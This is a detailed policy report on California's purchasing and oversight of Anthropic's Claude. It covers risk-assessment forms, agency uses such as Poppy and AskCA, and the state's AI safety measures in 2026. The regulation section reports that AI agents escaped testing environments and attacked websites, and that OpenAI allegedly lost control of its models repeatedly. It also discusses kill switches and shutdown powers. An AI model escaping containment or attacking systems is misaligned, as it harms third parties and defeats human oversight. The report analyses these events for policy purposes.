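Executive-branch state entities must complete a risk assessment before they order. The long version is the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), known as SIMM 5305-F. A department uses it to describe how it does a task now, which part the AI will take over or support, and what safeguards it will use. The department's chief information officer and information security officer sign it.

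Most office uses qualify for a shorter form, SIMM 150, where a department mainly ticks boxes. The form, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (California Department of Technology (CDT), 2025), needs the same two signatures. It lists twelve categories of use, including summarising, email, translation and spreadsheet formulas, each with suggested safeguards. CDT introduced it to reduce paperwork for low-risk uses, according to CDT's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025).

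Both forms use the same scale. A department rates how much harm a security failure could do, what data the AI will handle and what the output is for. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole use, so a tool that handles confidential data is high risk even if its failure would cause little harm.

| Rating | What puts a use there | What the department does before ordering |
|---|---|---|
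| Low | No personal or confidential data, and the output either plays no part in a decision or an expert checks it against the original source | Keeps the signed form on file |
| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the output leads to decisions in public programmes, supports decisions without an expert check, or involves critical or public-facing systems | Sends the long form to CDT and waits for its review; CDT may ask for a consultation |
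| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Sends the long form to CDT, consults CDT and waits for its recommendations |

The short form is only for "public information", which means anything the state could not lawfully withhold if someone requested it. Even an unpublished staff memo can qualify.

Claude qualifies for the short form less easily than a grammar checker would. The business version includes Claude Code, and the scale lists code assistants as moderate risk. A department must use the long form if any part of a product is moderate or high risk, so to use the short form it presumably has to switch Claude Code off. It must also limit live web searches to ca.gov sites and not give Claude to teams that handle personal or confidential data. Many state offices handle such data every day, so on a strict reading they could not use the short form even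 for harmless drafting.

The risk ratings for chatbots are also inconsistent. "Conversational GenAI (e.g., Chatbots)" is one of the twelve low-risk categories on the short form, and its examples include explaining policies and suggesting resources. But the scale printed in the same document lists internal chatbots "for resource finding and process advice" as moderate risk. Two careful officials could rate the same use of Claude differently, and only the one who rated it moderate would have to wait for CDT.

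### What a moderate or high rating adds

The long form has a second part for moderate and high-risk uses that lists mandatory safeguards. A person must verify the output, the supplier may not train its commercial models on the state's data, and the department must be able to provide the same service if the AI fails. All data must stay in the United States, so Anthropic's 10% surcharge for domestic processing is hard to avoid unless CDT negotiated it away. The department also explains how people will know they are dealing with AI and how to get an error corrected. Officials at the agency above the department sign this part.

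These uses also require extra contract terms, the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). Besides giving the state access to security logs, they do the following:

- They make the state's prompts, and the output those prompts produce, the state's data.
- They require the supplier to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of both its training data and its output, and to disclose the results. The state may audit either.
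- They require a watermark or other digital label on AI output that materially affects what the supplier delivers under the contract.

The training-data term is probably the hardest for Anthropic to meet, because it trained Claude on an enormous amount of text before California ordered any seats. A company that builds a chatbot from one department's manuals can report on the quality of those manuals fairly easily. CDT may have settled this in the statewide contract, but a department cannot drop the term by itself, because the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* prohibits changes to the special provisions without the state's approval.

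It is less clear when the provisions apply to a moderate-risk order. The State Contracting Manual's *Special Provisions* (2025) requires them when both the risk assessment and "a CDT GenAI consultation" indicate moderate or high risk. Under PS-033, though, CDT may review a moderate-risk use without a consultation. The notice doesn't mention the provisions, but it tells buyers to follow the manual. The State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* requires the provisions for moderate- and high-risk purchases regardless of method or price, so a department would be safer assuming they apply.

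It is also unclear whether a department should use this contract for such work at all, since the California Department of Technology (CDT) designed it for low-risk office tasks. PS-033 includes steps for moderate and high-risk uses, which implies that CDT will allow some of them. But after a review, CDT could presumably recommend buying something else.

### Cities, counties and independent state bodies

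A city can skip most of this because PS-033 only encourages local governments and independent state bodies to assess risk. They don't have to use the state's forms, consult CDT or wait for a review. A county hospital that wants Claude to summarise patient records can send in Form 20A without telling CDT what the seats are for, while a state department with the same plan has to go through the full high-risk procedure. The hospital still has to obey privacy law and any county rules.

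This is not surprising for local governments, because CDT has little authority over a city's internal affairs. It is more confusing for independent state bodies, such as the State Controller's office. California's State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, as it stood in February 2025, required "all State Entities" to complete the long form before awarding a contract, a term it defined to include offices headed by elected officials. The manual allowed exemptions by statute or policy, and PS-033 may be one. But the notice also tells buyers to comply with the manual, so a cautious controller might fill in the form anyway.

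### Three uses worked through the forms

Suppose an analyst wants Claude to draft an internal memo about a new meeting-room schedule. The use is low risk because the short form covers outlines and blocks of text, the memo contains nothing confidential, and no public programme depends on it. The department ticks the writing category, signs the form, files it and orders Claude.

The rating can change with the memo's content. A memo that recommends which of two training courses the department should offer supports a decision, so it stays low risk only if an expert checks Claude's output against the original sources. Otherwise it is moderate. A memo that discusses an employee's medical leave or a lawyer's advice is high risk. The scale also lists "drafting organizational documents" as moderate, a phrase that, read literally, would cover nearly every memo. CDT probably meant more consequential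 documents, because the example appears under critical infrastructure and safety, and the short form's definition of office productivity includes "document drafting".

If a health department wants Claude to summarise case files that contain diagnoses, it can't use the short form, which covers summarising only for public or non-sensitive material. Medical history counts as personal information and health records as confidential, so this use is high risk even if the summaries are routine. The department must complete both parts of the long form, consult the California Department of Technology (CDT) and wait before going ahead. CDT suggests further safeguards for health data, including patients' explicit consent and an ethics board. These are samples, from which the department chooses those that suit its work.

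The rating could fall if staff removed everything confidential or identifying before using Claude. But they would have to read each file closely to do that, which might take as long as writing the summary.

Under California's State Administrative Manual, executive-branch entities also had to prohibit staff from entering confidential data into "commercially available GenAI". That wording appears to cover Claude, but the ban was probably aimed at public chatbots and personal accounts. The high-risk procedure exists largely for confidential data, so it would make little sense if the ban covered every commercial product. A department should get CDT to confirm this interpretation in the consultation.

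The third case is a department that wants Claude to help decide who qualifies for a housing benefit. The scale lists "service eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance" as an example of moderate risk, but the moderate level excludes personal data. A real application includes a name, an address and an income, so using Claude on it is high risk. The moderate rating would fit, for example, testing draft eligibility rules on invented applicants.

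The department would have to state on the long form whether the output affects access to housing, and caseworkers would have to verify the output. The department might also have to report the system under a separate 2023 law, which requires CDT to keep an inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". These systems produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human decisions with serious effects on people. If Claude labelled each applicant "eligible" or "not eligible", the law would probably apply. If it only summarised the application for a caseworker who reviewed the whole file, the department could more easily argue that the law did not apply.

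In 2026, legislators considered a firmer limit, SB 1248, which would have stopped state agencies from using automated output as the sole basis for an adverse decision about a person's services, according to a California Legislature analysis. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the bill died in the appropriations process in May. The requirement for a person to check AI output used in decisions is therefore still administration policy, which is easier to change than a statute.

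### Self-assessment and the missing central check

A department decides for itself which rating applies, according to the State of California's *How to do a risk assessment*. This makes sense because the department knows its own work better than CDT does, and most requests will be for drafting and summarising that hardly needs outside review. If CDT had to approve each of these requests, the high-risk cases would wait in the same queue.

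But a low rating also spares a department the wait, the long form and the special provisions, so officials have a reason to choose it when a use is borderline. CDT is unlikely to notice if they do. It receives every Form 20A, so it can tell which departments are buying Claude, but PS-033 tells departments with low-risk uses, "Do NOT submit the GenAI Risk Assessment to CDT." The public can't easily check either, since CDT treats completed forms as confidential and they may be exempt from public records requests.

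This is a change from the usual rule. The February 2025 manual told departments to send CDT their assessments at every risk level, and CDT's October 2025 notice applied the same process to the new short form. The state's general guidance on buying AI still tells departments to open a case with CDT for all risk levels. A department that buys Claude outside SITeS therefore seems to have to report a low-risk use that it would not have to report under the statewide agreement.

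The change probably saves little time. Under the October 2025 procedure, a department could go ahead with a low-risk purchase once it had submitted the form. It had to open a case and wait for a CDT representative to provide a secure place to upload documents, but it didn't have to wait for a review. CDT could have avoided most of that delay by asking departments to attach the risk form to Form 20A. The contract CDT has already negotiated saves more time, and CDT could have kept that saving while still collecting the forms.

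CDT can still audit low ratings and requires departments to keep the paperwork for that purpose. It does not appear to have published any audits of SITeS purchases. Auditing the forms would also miss some of the risk, because departments rate a planned use and Claude can do many other things. An employee with a seat bought for drafting could also paste in a benefits claim. The short form requires a new assessment when a department turns on additional features, but pasting in a different document doesn't involve a new feature.

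The inventory required by the 2023 law is the best evidence of how well departments classify their own systems. In the inventory's first year, the state reported no high-risk automated decision systems. In June 2026, about two weeks before the Claude announcement, it reported six in use. One was COMPAS, which the prison system had used for at least a decade, KPBS noted. Another detects fraud in unemployment claims. At the end of 2020, a fraud detection system used by the employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people.

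The California Department of Technology (CDT) attributed the higher count to closer questioning of agencies. But CDT's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) reports that it interviewed only agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six of them withdrew their reports after reassessing their systems. Such interviews are better at catching risk ratings that are too high than ones that are too low, and low ratings are the main danger with Claude. The inventory's error rate may not apply to the purchasing forms, which define high risk differently, but both rely on the same kind of official to interpret similar wording.

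Sending every form to CDT would help only if its staff had time to read them. In December 2025 the California State Auditor (2025) again listed CDT as a high-risk agency, as it has been since 2007, because CDT had not made enough progress in overseeing state technology projects. The auditor was not examining AI purchases. Still, CDT could more realistically check a random sample of low-risk forms each year than review them all, and the checks would give departments some reason to rate borderline uses honestly.

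## What California agencies use Claude for

California agencies were already using Claude when Newsom announced the half-price agreement. On 29 June 2026, the Governor's Office named five uses: the public consultation website Engaged California, the state's own assistant Poppy, customer service at the Department of Motor Vehicles, internal work at the Department of Health Care Services, and the search for security flaws in state software. It did not mention the tax department's call-centre tool, which also runs on Claude. The most prominent new use since June is AskCA, an assistant for the public that Newsom introduced in September.

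### Engaged California

On its Engaged California site, the state asks people a policy question, lets them discuss it and publishes a summary of what they wrote. The Office of Data and Innovation, a state team that helps departments improve their services, runs the site. GovTech's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* dates the first pilot to February 2025, when the state asked people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires about recovery. They left 2,500 comments over six months, according to the California Governor's Office's *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026). In autumn 2025, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient. The third round, on AI and jobs, is the first open to all Californians.

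The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* gives the fullest account of the AI's part. Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. Staff first asked a model to extract problems and solutions from each comment so they could count the most popular solutions. This failed because the comments were long and often contained several ideas. Researchers then sorted a random sample by hand, and the team settled on 10 themes and 65 subthemes, which the AI applied to the remaining comments.

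Data engineers compared the model's labels with the researchers' and looked for patterns in its mistakes. The model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify. The team wrote fuller definitions to reduce such errors and labeled the last difficult comments by hand.

The office did not name the model it used, so Claude may not have done the labelling, although the governor's office credits Claude with helping to "facilitate" the platform. It also did not publish how often the AI agreed with the researchers or how much time it saved. At two minutes per comment, one person could have read all 2,477 in about two weeks. AI would save far more time in the statewide round if tens of thousands of people respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which has helped the state develop these methods, says another benefit is that officials can trace a recommendation back to the comments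 behind it, which also lets sceptical readers check the summary.

### Poppy

The California Department of Technology (CDT) built Poppy, an assistant for state workers. Workers can put the same question to Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT or Amazon's Nova and compare the answers side by side, according to CDT's *Powering business transformation in state government*. CDT has not published how many questions go to each model, so Poppy's user numbers don't show how many workers use Claude.

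A free pilot of Poppy ran from 29 September 2025 to 30 June 2026 and allowed up to 100 users per department, according to *Poppy Pilot*, from the California Department of Technology (CDT). By February 2026 it had more than 2,600 users in 66 departments, StateScoop reported. When Poppy opened to all departments on 1 July, it still had only about 2,700 users in about 70 departments, according to CDT's *Poppy* (2026). Seventy departments could have enrolled 7,000 people, so they filled fewer than 40% of the places. Demand may have been modest, but CDT had also warned that it would admit users only as fast as it could support them.

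Employees use Poppy mostly for ordinary office work. Human resources staff draft materials for new employees and plan for retirements, lawyers analyse policy, and others fill in state forms. Employees are not allowed to enter health, tax, criminal justice or payment card data, or anything that identifies a person. Poppy has a filter to catch such data, but the California Department of Technology's *Meet Poppy* warns that the filter can miss some and that Poppy "can be confidently wrong".

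The evidence of Poppy's benefits consists of testimonials. The California Department of Technology (CDT) reported that pilot users saved time on high-volume tasks but did not say how much. An employee of the State Water Resources Control Board, who uses Poppy to review code, expects it to save "hundreds of hours". CDT asked for $1 million to expand Poppy in 2026–27. Its budget request, *Poppy* (2026), lists faster adoption, lower costs and better security as outcomes but includes no measurements of them.

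*Rate Adjustments* (2026), from the California Department of Technology (CDT), projects $165,460 in revenue from the department's own assistant for December 2026. At $8 per user, that would mean about 20,700 users, or 8% of the state workforce. This is a rough conversion, because a department can also pay a flat fee and share the usage among all its staff. But if CDT expected its own low-priced assistant to reach so few employees, it would be surprising if Claude seats had spread much further by then.

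Since 2 September, departments have also been able to order a separate copy of Poppy and choose which models it offers. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available* (2026) lists a starting price of $7,500, plus AI usage and a 2.79% fee. A department could give its staff Claude this way without buying Claude seats.

### The motor vehicle and health care departments

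The DMV uses Claude "to improve customer service and lower wait times", according to the governor's office, and CDT gave almost the same description. Neither said whether Claude answers drivers' questions, helps clerks look up rules, sorts paperwork or does something else. They also did not say when the DMV started using Claude, how many employees use it, or how long customers waited before and after.

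Nebraska has published figures for a similar project, which may not use Claude. A pilot at its DMV produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services and reduced calls by 20% in some areas, according to StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services*. Sending people to a website could plausibly shorten queues, but calls would also fall if people gave up after an unhelpful answer. To tell the difference, Nebraska would need to know how many people who used the assistant finished their task.

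The Department of Health Care Services uses Claude for "internal workflows to better assist Medicaid recipients". The California Department of Technology said only that these workflows support Medicaid administration. The state's own description is the only public one, and it gives no date, scale or results.

Projects elsewhere suggest how California agencies could use Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic and Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, began developing a tool for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Caseworkers use it to interpret complicated benefit rules, StateScoop reported. Such a tool can be useful without access to client files. Maryland has had a Claude chatbot since June 2025 for a food benefit that reaches more than 600,000 people. Anthropic says the chatbot has reduced calls but doesn't say by how much.

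### Scanning and patching state code

CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use Claude Security and Claude Code to find flaws in state software, decide which are most urgent and repair them. Simpler scanners search for known patterns of bad code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product also traces how data moves through a program and reads the history of changes, which should help it find flaws that depend on several parts of the code. After a full first scan, it checks later changes. The agencies have not announced how much code they have scanned or how many flaws they have fixed.

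California's security staff were following Anthropic's models before the June agreement. In April, Cal-CSIC, the state's cybersecurity centre, circulated a bulletin about Mythos, an Anthropic model that federal agencies were also testing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) told other organisations that, according to Anthropic, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Attackers with a similar model could find and exploit flaws in old state systems.

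California joined Anthropic's $15 million cyber defence programme in June, before the half-price agreement. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each in Claude credits, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. If each got the maximum, the money would cover 150 governments, a tiny share of those in the United States. Anthropic may offer extra places to large local bodies, including the special districts that run power, water, transit and ports.

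Participants work in groups and get weekly training from Anthropic's engineers, along with ready-made instructions for common security tasks. They use Anthropic's publicly available models, not Mythos, which is reserved for a separate programme called Project Glasswing. The offer came as states were trying to replace federal cybersecurity funding that the Trump administration had cancelled. As evidence that the tools work, Anthropic said one state's security team had found more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. It did not name the state or say how serious the vulnerabilities were.

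The Canadian province of Alberta has published much more about its use of Claude. A team there scanned 466 million lines of code in 20 hours with about 50 Claude agents, according to Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). The scan covered all the province's code, including about 1,280 applications, and most of it had never had a systematic security review. Claude could often write and test a repair, but engineers approved each one before using it. Alberta estimated that a similar review by people would have taken more than six years and cost more than $2 billion, according to BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government*.

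These numbers measure speed better than benefit. Alberta had not planned to spend $2 billion on a manual review, so it did not save that money. Claude probably did not read every line closely, since each agent would have needed to cover 466,000 lines an hour. The agents ran a rules engine that flagged known patterns, then reviewed what it had flagged. Anthropic's case study does not report how many flaws the team found, how many of them were real or how many were fixed.

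False alarms matter because an engineer has to investigate each one. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, computer scientist Justin Cappos said AI tools had done better than expected at finding and patching complex flaws, but he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". California could resolve much of the uncertainty about how well the tools work on its own systems by publishing how many confirmed flaws it has repaired and how much staff time this took, without identifying the systems.

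### AskCA

AskCA is the clearest public example of an agency using the free help that came with the agreement. The Office of Data and Innovation built AskCA's knowledge base with Claude, and Anthropic provides advice and technical assistance through its partnership with the state (California Governor's Office, *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool*, 2026). Newsom introduced AskCA as a prototype on 9 September and invited residents to sign up as testers. It also carries out his March instruction to organise services around events in people's lives, though it was introduced about six weeks after the deadline.

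AskCA lets users describe a situation, such as having a child or recovering from a fire, then searches official state, federal and county sources and replies with next steps and links, in English or Spanish. In *California government AI assistant*, the State of California warns that AskCA may get things wrong and says staff review conversations to find errors. Early testers included more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 other people.

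The state's human resources department, CalHR, planned to open the first live service based on AskCA on 30 September. Job seekers would upload a résumé and see which state jobs matched their experience. Two outside groups, U.S. Digital Response and Stanford University's RegLab, are helping measure AskCA's performance. The September announcement included no results from them.

### Take-up since June

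In its 12 August update, the California Governor's Office repeated the DMV, health care and security examples from June but did not say how many seats or orders there were. All three examples predate the agreement, so they don't show that it brought in new customers.

The update did include figures for other projects. About 15,000 taxpayers had used a new sales tax form, saving a total of 900 hours, and a shared hiring pilot had cut the time spent screening and interviewing candidates by 75%. The governor's office evidently tends to publish results when it has them. Six weeks was too short to measure much about Claude, but the state could have counted orders in that time.

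The California Department of Technology's *Newsroom* had no headline about Claude between 8 July and 6 November, though it ran an article in October on how the California Workforce Development Board uses Poppy. The department could publish the number of seats from its order forms at any time.

The local purchases on public record came before the agreement. Orange County has a three-year contract, which Govly lists with a contact at the sheriff's department. The Los Angeles County Library ordered five licences from a reseller for $2,500 in March 2026, according to Govly's *LA County Library purchases Claude AI Team Prorated Standard User licenses*. It bought two more for $320 in April, according to Govly's *Purchase of Claude AI Team Prorated Standard User licenses*.

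The library's April licences cost about $75 a month each, nearly four times the $20 Anthropic charges for a standard Team seat billed annually. The short term or the reseller's fees may explain some of the difference. All seven licences expired on 17 June, twelve days before Newsom's announcement, so the library would have been an obvious early customer for the state's price. Neither the governor's August update nor CDT's July announcement named a city or county that had placed an order.

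### Which uses fit the SITeS contracts

CDT designed the SITeS contracts for low-risk office work, but most of the uses the state advertises go beyond that. Only Poppy has a published risk rating. The other ratings in this table are estimates based on CDT's scale and public descriptions of the uses.

| Use | Likely risk rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged California | Moderate, or high if comments identify people | The summaries inform public policy |
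| Poppy | Moderate (CDT's own rating) | CDT bans personal and confidential data |
| DMV | Moderate if the public uses it, high if it handles drivers' records | The purpose is customer service |
| Health care department | Low for some research on rules, high for patients' files | "Internal workflows" could mean either |
| Code scanning | Moderate or high | CDT lists code assistants as moderate, and details of unrepaired flaws are probably confidential |
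| AskCA | Moderate, or high for résumés | The public uses it, and résumés contain personal data |

Uses rated moderate or high would need a fuller review, and some may also need a different contract. A per-seat discount does not help with AskCA, whose public users hold no seats, or with Poppy, which sends each question to an outside model through an API. The state could buy API access through one of the California Department of Technology's cloud contracts.

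Simple drafting and summarising fit the SITeS contracts best, but those are also the tasks where Poppy competes most strongly with Claude. Poppy is cheaper, and departments can use it without completing a risk assessment because CDT assessed the whole service once and controls its safeguards. Claude has the greatest advantage in work such as long coding projects and case files with personal data, much of which is not low-risk.

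### Evidence of benefit

California's difficulty in showing results is common. Code for America found in 2026 that states were rapidly starting low-risk AI pilots but had not worked out how to measure their impact, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The tools might create more work for staff in the short term. The analysis named seven leading states, including Texas, Maryland and Pennsylvania, but not California. The ranking assessed states' ability to govern AI over the long term, so it is not evidence that California's tools work badly. Code for America builds tools with Anthropic, so it has little reason to understate what AI can do for governments.

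The closest California has come to a completed trial of Claude is the tax department's call-centre pilot, but the state never published how much time it saved. OpenAI said employees in a Pennsylvania pilot of ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. That is about a fifth of an eight-hour day, and a saving that large should lead to shorter queues or smaller backlogs. Evidence of either would be more convincing than a figure from the company that sells the product.

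Claude could pay for itself by saving far less time than that. State departments paid an average of about $45 an hour in 2025, judging from the controller's payroll figures. If a half-price seat costs $10 a month and its user incurs another $20 in usage charges, Claude covers its cost by saving 40 minutes a month. Most regular users could probably save that much, even after accounting for the time they spend checking its work.

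Mistakes are a bigger concern than the price. An error in a meeting summary wastes a few minutes, but an error in a Medicaid case could delay someone's treatment. A pilot that records only time saved would not capture either kind of error. The DMV could run a much better test at little cost by giving Claude to some field offices first and comparing their waiting times and error rates with those of the other offices.

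## Regulating AI companies while buying from them

California both regulates Anthropic and buys from it, and being a customer could make it a weaker regulator. Restricting Claude could disrupt the work of state employees who rely on it. Governor Newsom also has a reason not to find fault with Claude, because his office has advertised it, as Nitzberg reported in *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI* (2026). If this worry is right, we would expect California to have become more lenient with AI companies after June 2026, or to have treated Anthropic better than its competitors. The state's record since then allows a partial test of both predictions.

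### California's AI measures in 2026

In May, Newsom signed an executive order on AI's disruption of the workforce, and a job-loss tracker followed in June. Neither limited what an AI developer could build or sell, because an executive order directs state agencies and the tracker only counts losses.

The state became much more active in September, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from testing environments and attacked other organisations' websites. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in development. On 18 September Newsom told the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend new safety rules by 16 November. He wanted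 proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes them publish, and wider reporting of incidents. He also asked for a "kill switch", a way to shut off a dangerous model, although two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included one.

He also signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Other new laws dealt with data centres and protecting children from technology.

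On 30 September, his last day to act on the year's bills, Newsom signed a group of laws about AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored most of them, lists these:

- SB 947 bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire someone without human oversight and corroborating data.
- SB 951 gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and tells the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring.
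- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collecting data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1979 requires licensed health professionals, not AI, to make the decisions in clinical practice.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025, and legislators weakened the new one before it reached him. They removed an appeals process for workers, the right to sue employers to force compliance, and coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Two more union-backed bills still awaited his decision when that story appeared. One would prohibit replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would protect health workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation. The headline of an updated version, Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives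 labor most of what it demanded* (2026), suggests that at least some of the last decisions favored the unions.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state blames OpenAI's test agents for a July attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, 2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and endangering state computer systems (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its models at least 80 times (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026,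 summarizing a Los Angeles Times column). Bonta wrote in his newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

The recommendations Newsom had ordered came out two days after the lawsuit. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations would replace much of SB 53's approach, under which companies choose their own precautions and disclose them. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to show that they can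 shut a model down, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

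The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session in September, but he leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra wrote that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

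| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January | Must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed | Apply mainly to the auditors who might assess its models |
| SB 947, SB 951, AB 1331 and AB 1883 | Signed | Apply to it as an employer, not as a developer |
| AB 1979 | Signed | Limits how health providers can use Claude |
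| November recommendations | Not yet law | Would apply if legislators adopt them |
| Attorney general's lawsuit | Pending | None, because OpenAI is the defendant |

SB 53 was therefore still the main California law on how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. In the autumn the state proposed many changes to how the company works, but it had enacted few of them.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 15 October, while the agency was preparing its recommendations. It argued that when a review finds that a model poses a serious risk, "the government should be able to ask a ...". Rozen (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* that the letter echoed Anthropic's earlier policy proposals. The position was still a big change from July 2024, when Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to let the state act only in narrow cases before any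 harm had occurred.

Anthropic was much less supportive of kill switches. It warned that requiring developers to build a switch for an entire model could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer. A court order would also give a company a chance to argue its case, which an emergency order from an official might not. Anthropic received an emergency order in June, when the Trump administration told it to restrict foreign access to two of its models immediately. The Commerce Department later lifted the order.

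The agency recommended the shutdown rules anyway. Its 48-hour reporting deadline is stricter than the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 that Anthropic had asked legislators to extend.

Even so, Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. The statement came from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had named its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 2026). Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court (Pho, *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, 2026) and was one of three leaders of the expert group that advised Newsom on frontier AI before SB 53.

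Cuéllar, one of the people Newsom asked how to regulate AI companies, now speaks for one of them. This is a fair concern but weak evidence of improper influence. He joined Anthropic more than a year after the group finished its work and five weeks after the Claude announcement, and there is no public evidence that he took part in the purchase. The group had also recommended outside assessment of AI models well before he joined a company that would have to undergo it.

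### Whether the agreement softened regulation

California was no gentler with AI companies in general after June. Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, but in 2026 he promoted a report that recommended one. The hacking incidents are the obvious reason, and he might have gone further if the state had not been buying Claude. But the shutdown rules and the 48-hour deadline are good evidence against the worry that the purchase softened regulation, because on both points the agency recommended something Anthropic had argued against. The evidence would be stronger if the state had had to give anything up to make the proposals, but Newsom can endorse strict rules in November and leave the fight over them to Becerra.

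The comparison with OpenAI is less reassuring. Agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from testing, but Bonta sued only OpenAI, which had no statewide agreement with California at the time. This is consistent with favouritism, but there are more ordinary explanations. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing investigators, and Kuang did not report similar accusations against Anthropic. The lawsuit did not keep OpenAI out of state purchasing, since the company announced its own agreement 18 days later. A proper test for favouritism would need a case in which Anthropic had behaved as badly as OpenAI allegedly did, and no such case is publicly known.

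The usual reply to concerns about a conflict of interest is that different people do the buying and the regulating. CDT negotiates contracts, the Legislature writes the laws, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Newsom cannot order Bonta to drop a case against a favoured supplier.

This separation works well for penalties but less well for the earlier stages of regulation, where officials collect information and design rules:

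- The Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November recommendations, is CDT's parent agency.
- The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' safety reports under SB 53 and uses Claude itself.
- CDT will advise each year on which developers and models SB 53 should cover.

None of these arrangements has visibly helped Anthropic, but an official in one of these offices could easily come to think of the company as a partner first. The November report describes the same problem among auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. The agency suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Neither the governor's office nor Lost Coast Outpost listed a similar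 safeguard for state offices that buy from the companies they oversee.

Buying and regulating could conflict most directly over the shutdown power. If officials could order Anthropic to switch off a model, they might also disable a tool their own departments use. That would cause little disruption today, because Claude does not seem to be widespread in state offices, but the decision would be much harder if half the workforce depended on it. California's purchasing rules already partly address this problem by requiring a department with a moderate- or high-risk use to be able to provide the same service if the AI fails. Working backup plans would make it easier for the state to act against a supplier, which gives CDT an additional reason to check them.

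### Lobbying, donations and the presidential race

Axios reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic have been "highly involved" in California bills and ballot initiatives, often together with online safety groups and with mixed results. Anthropic declined to comment on Newsom's March order about AI purchasing, while OpenAI praised him for "continuing to lead on AI".

Anthropic also donated $20 million to a bipartisan advocacy group that focuses on AI safeguards and transparency. In April it announced AnthroPAC, a political action committee meant to support federal candidates in both parties and funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. In October it started a programme to advise presidential candidates on AI policy ahead of the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). None of these reports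 describes a donation to Newsom.

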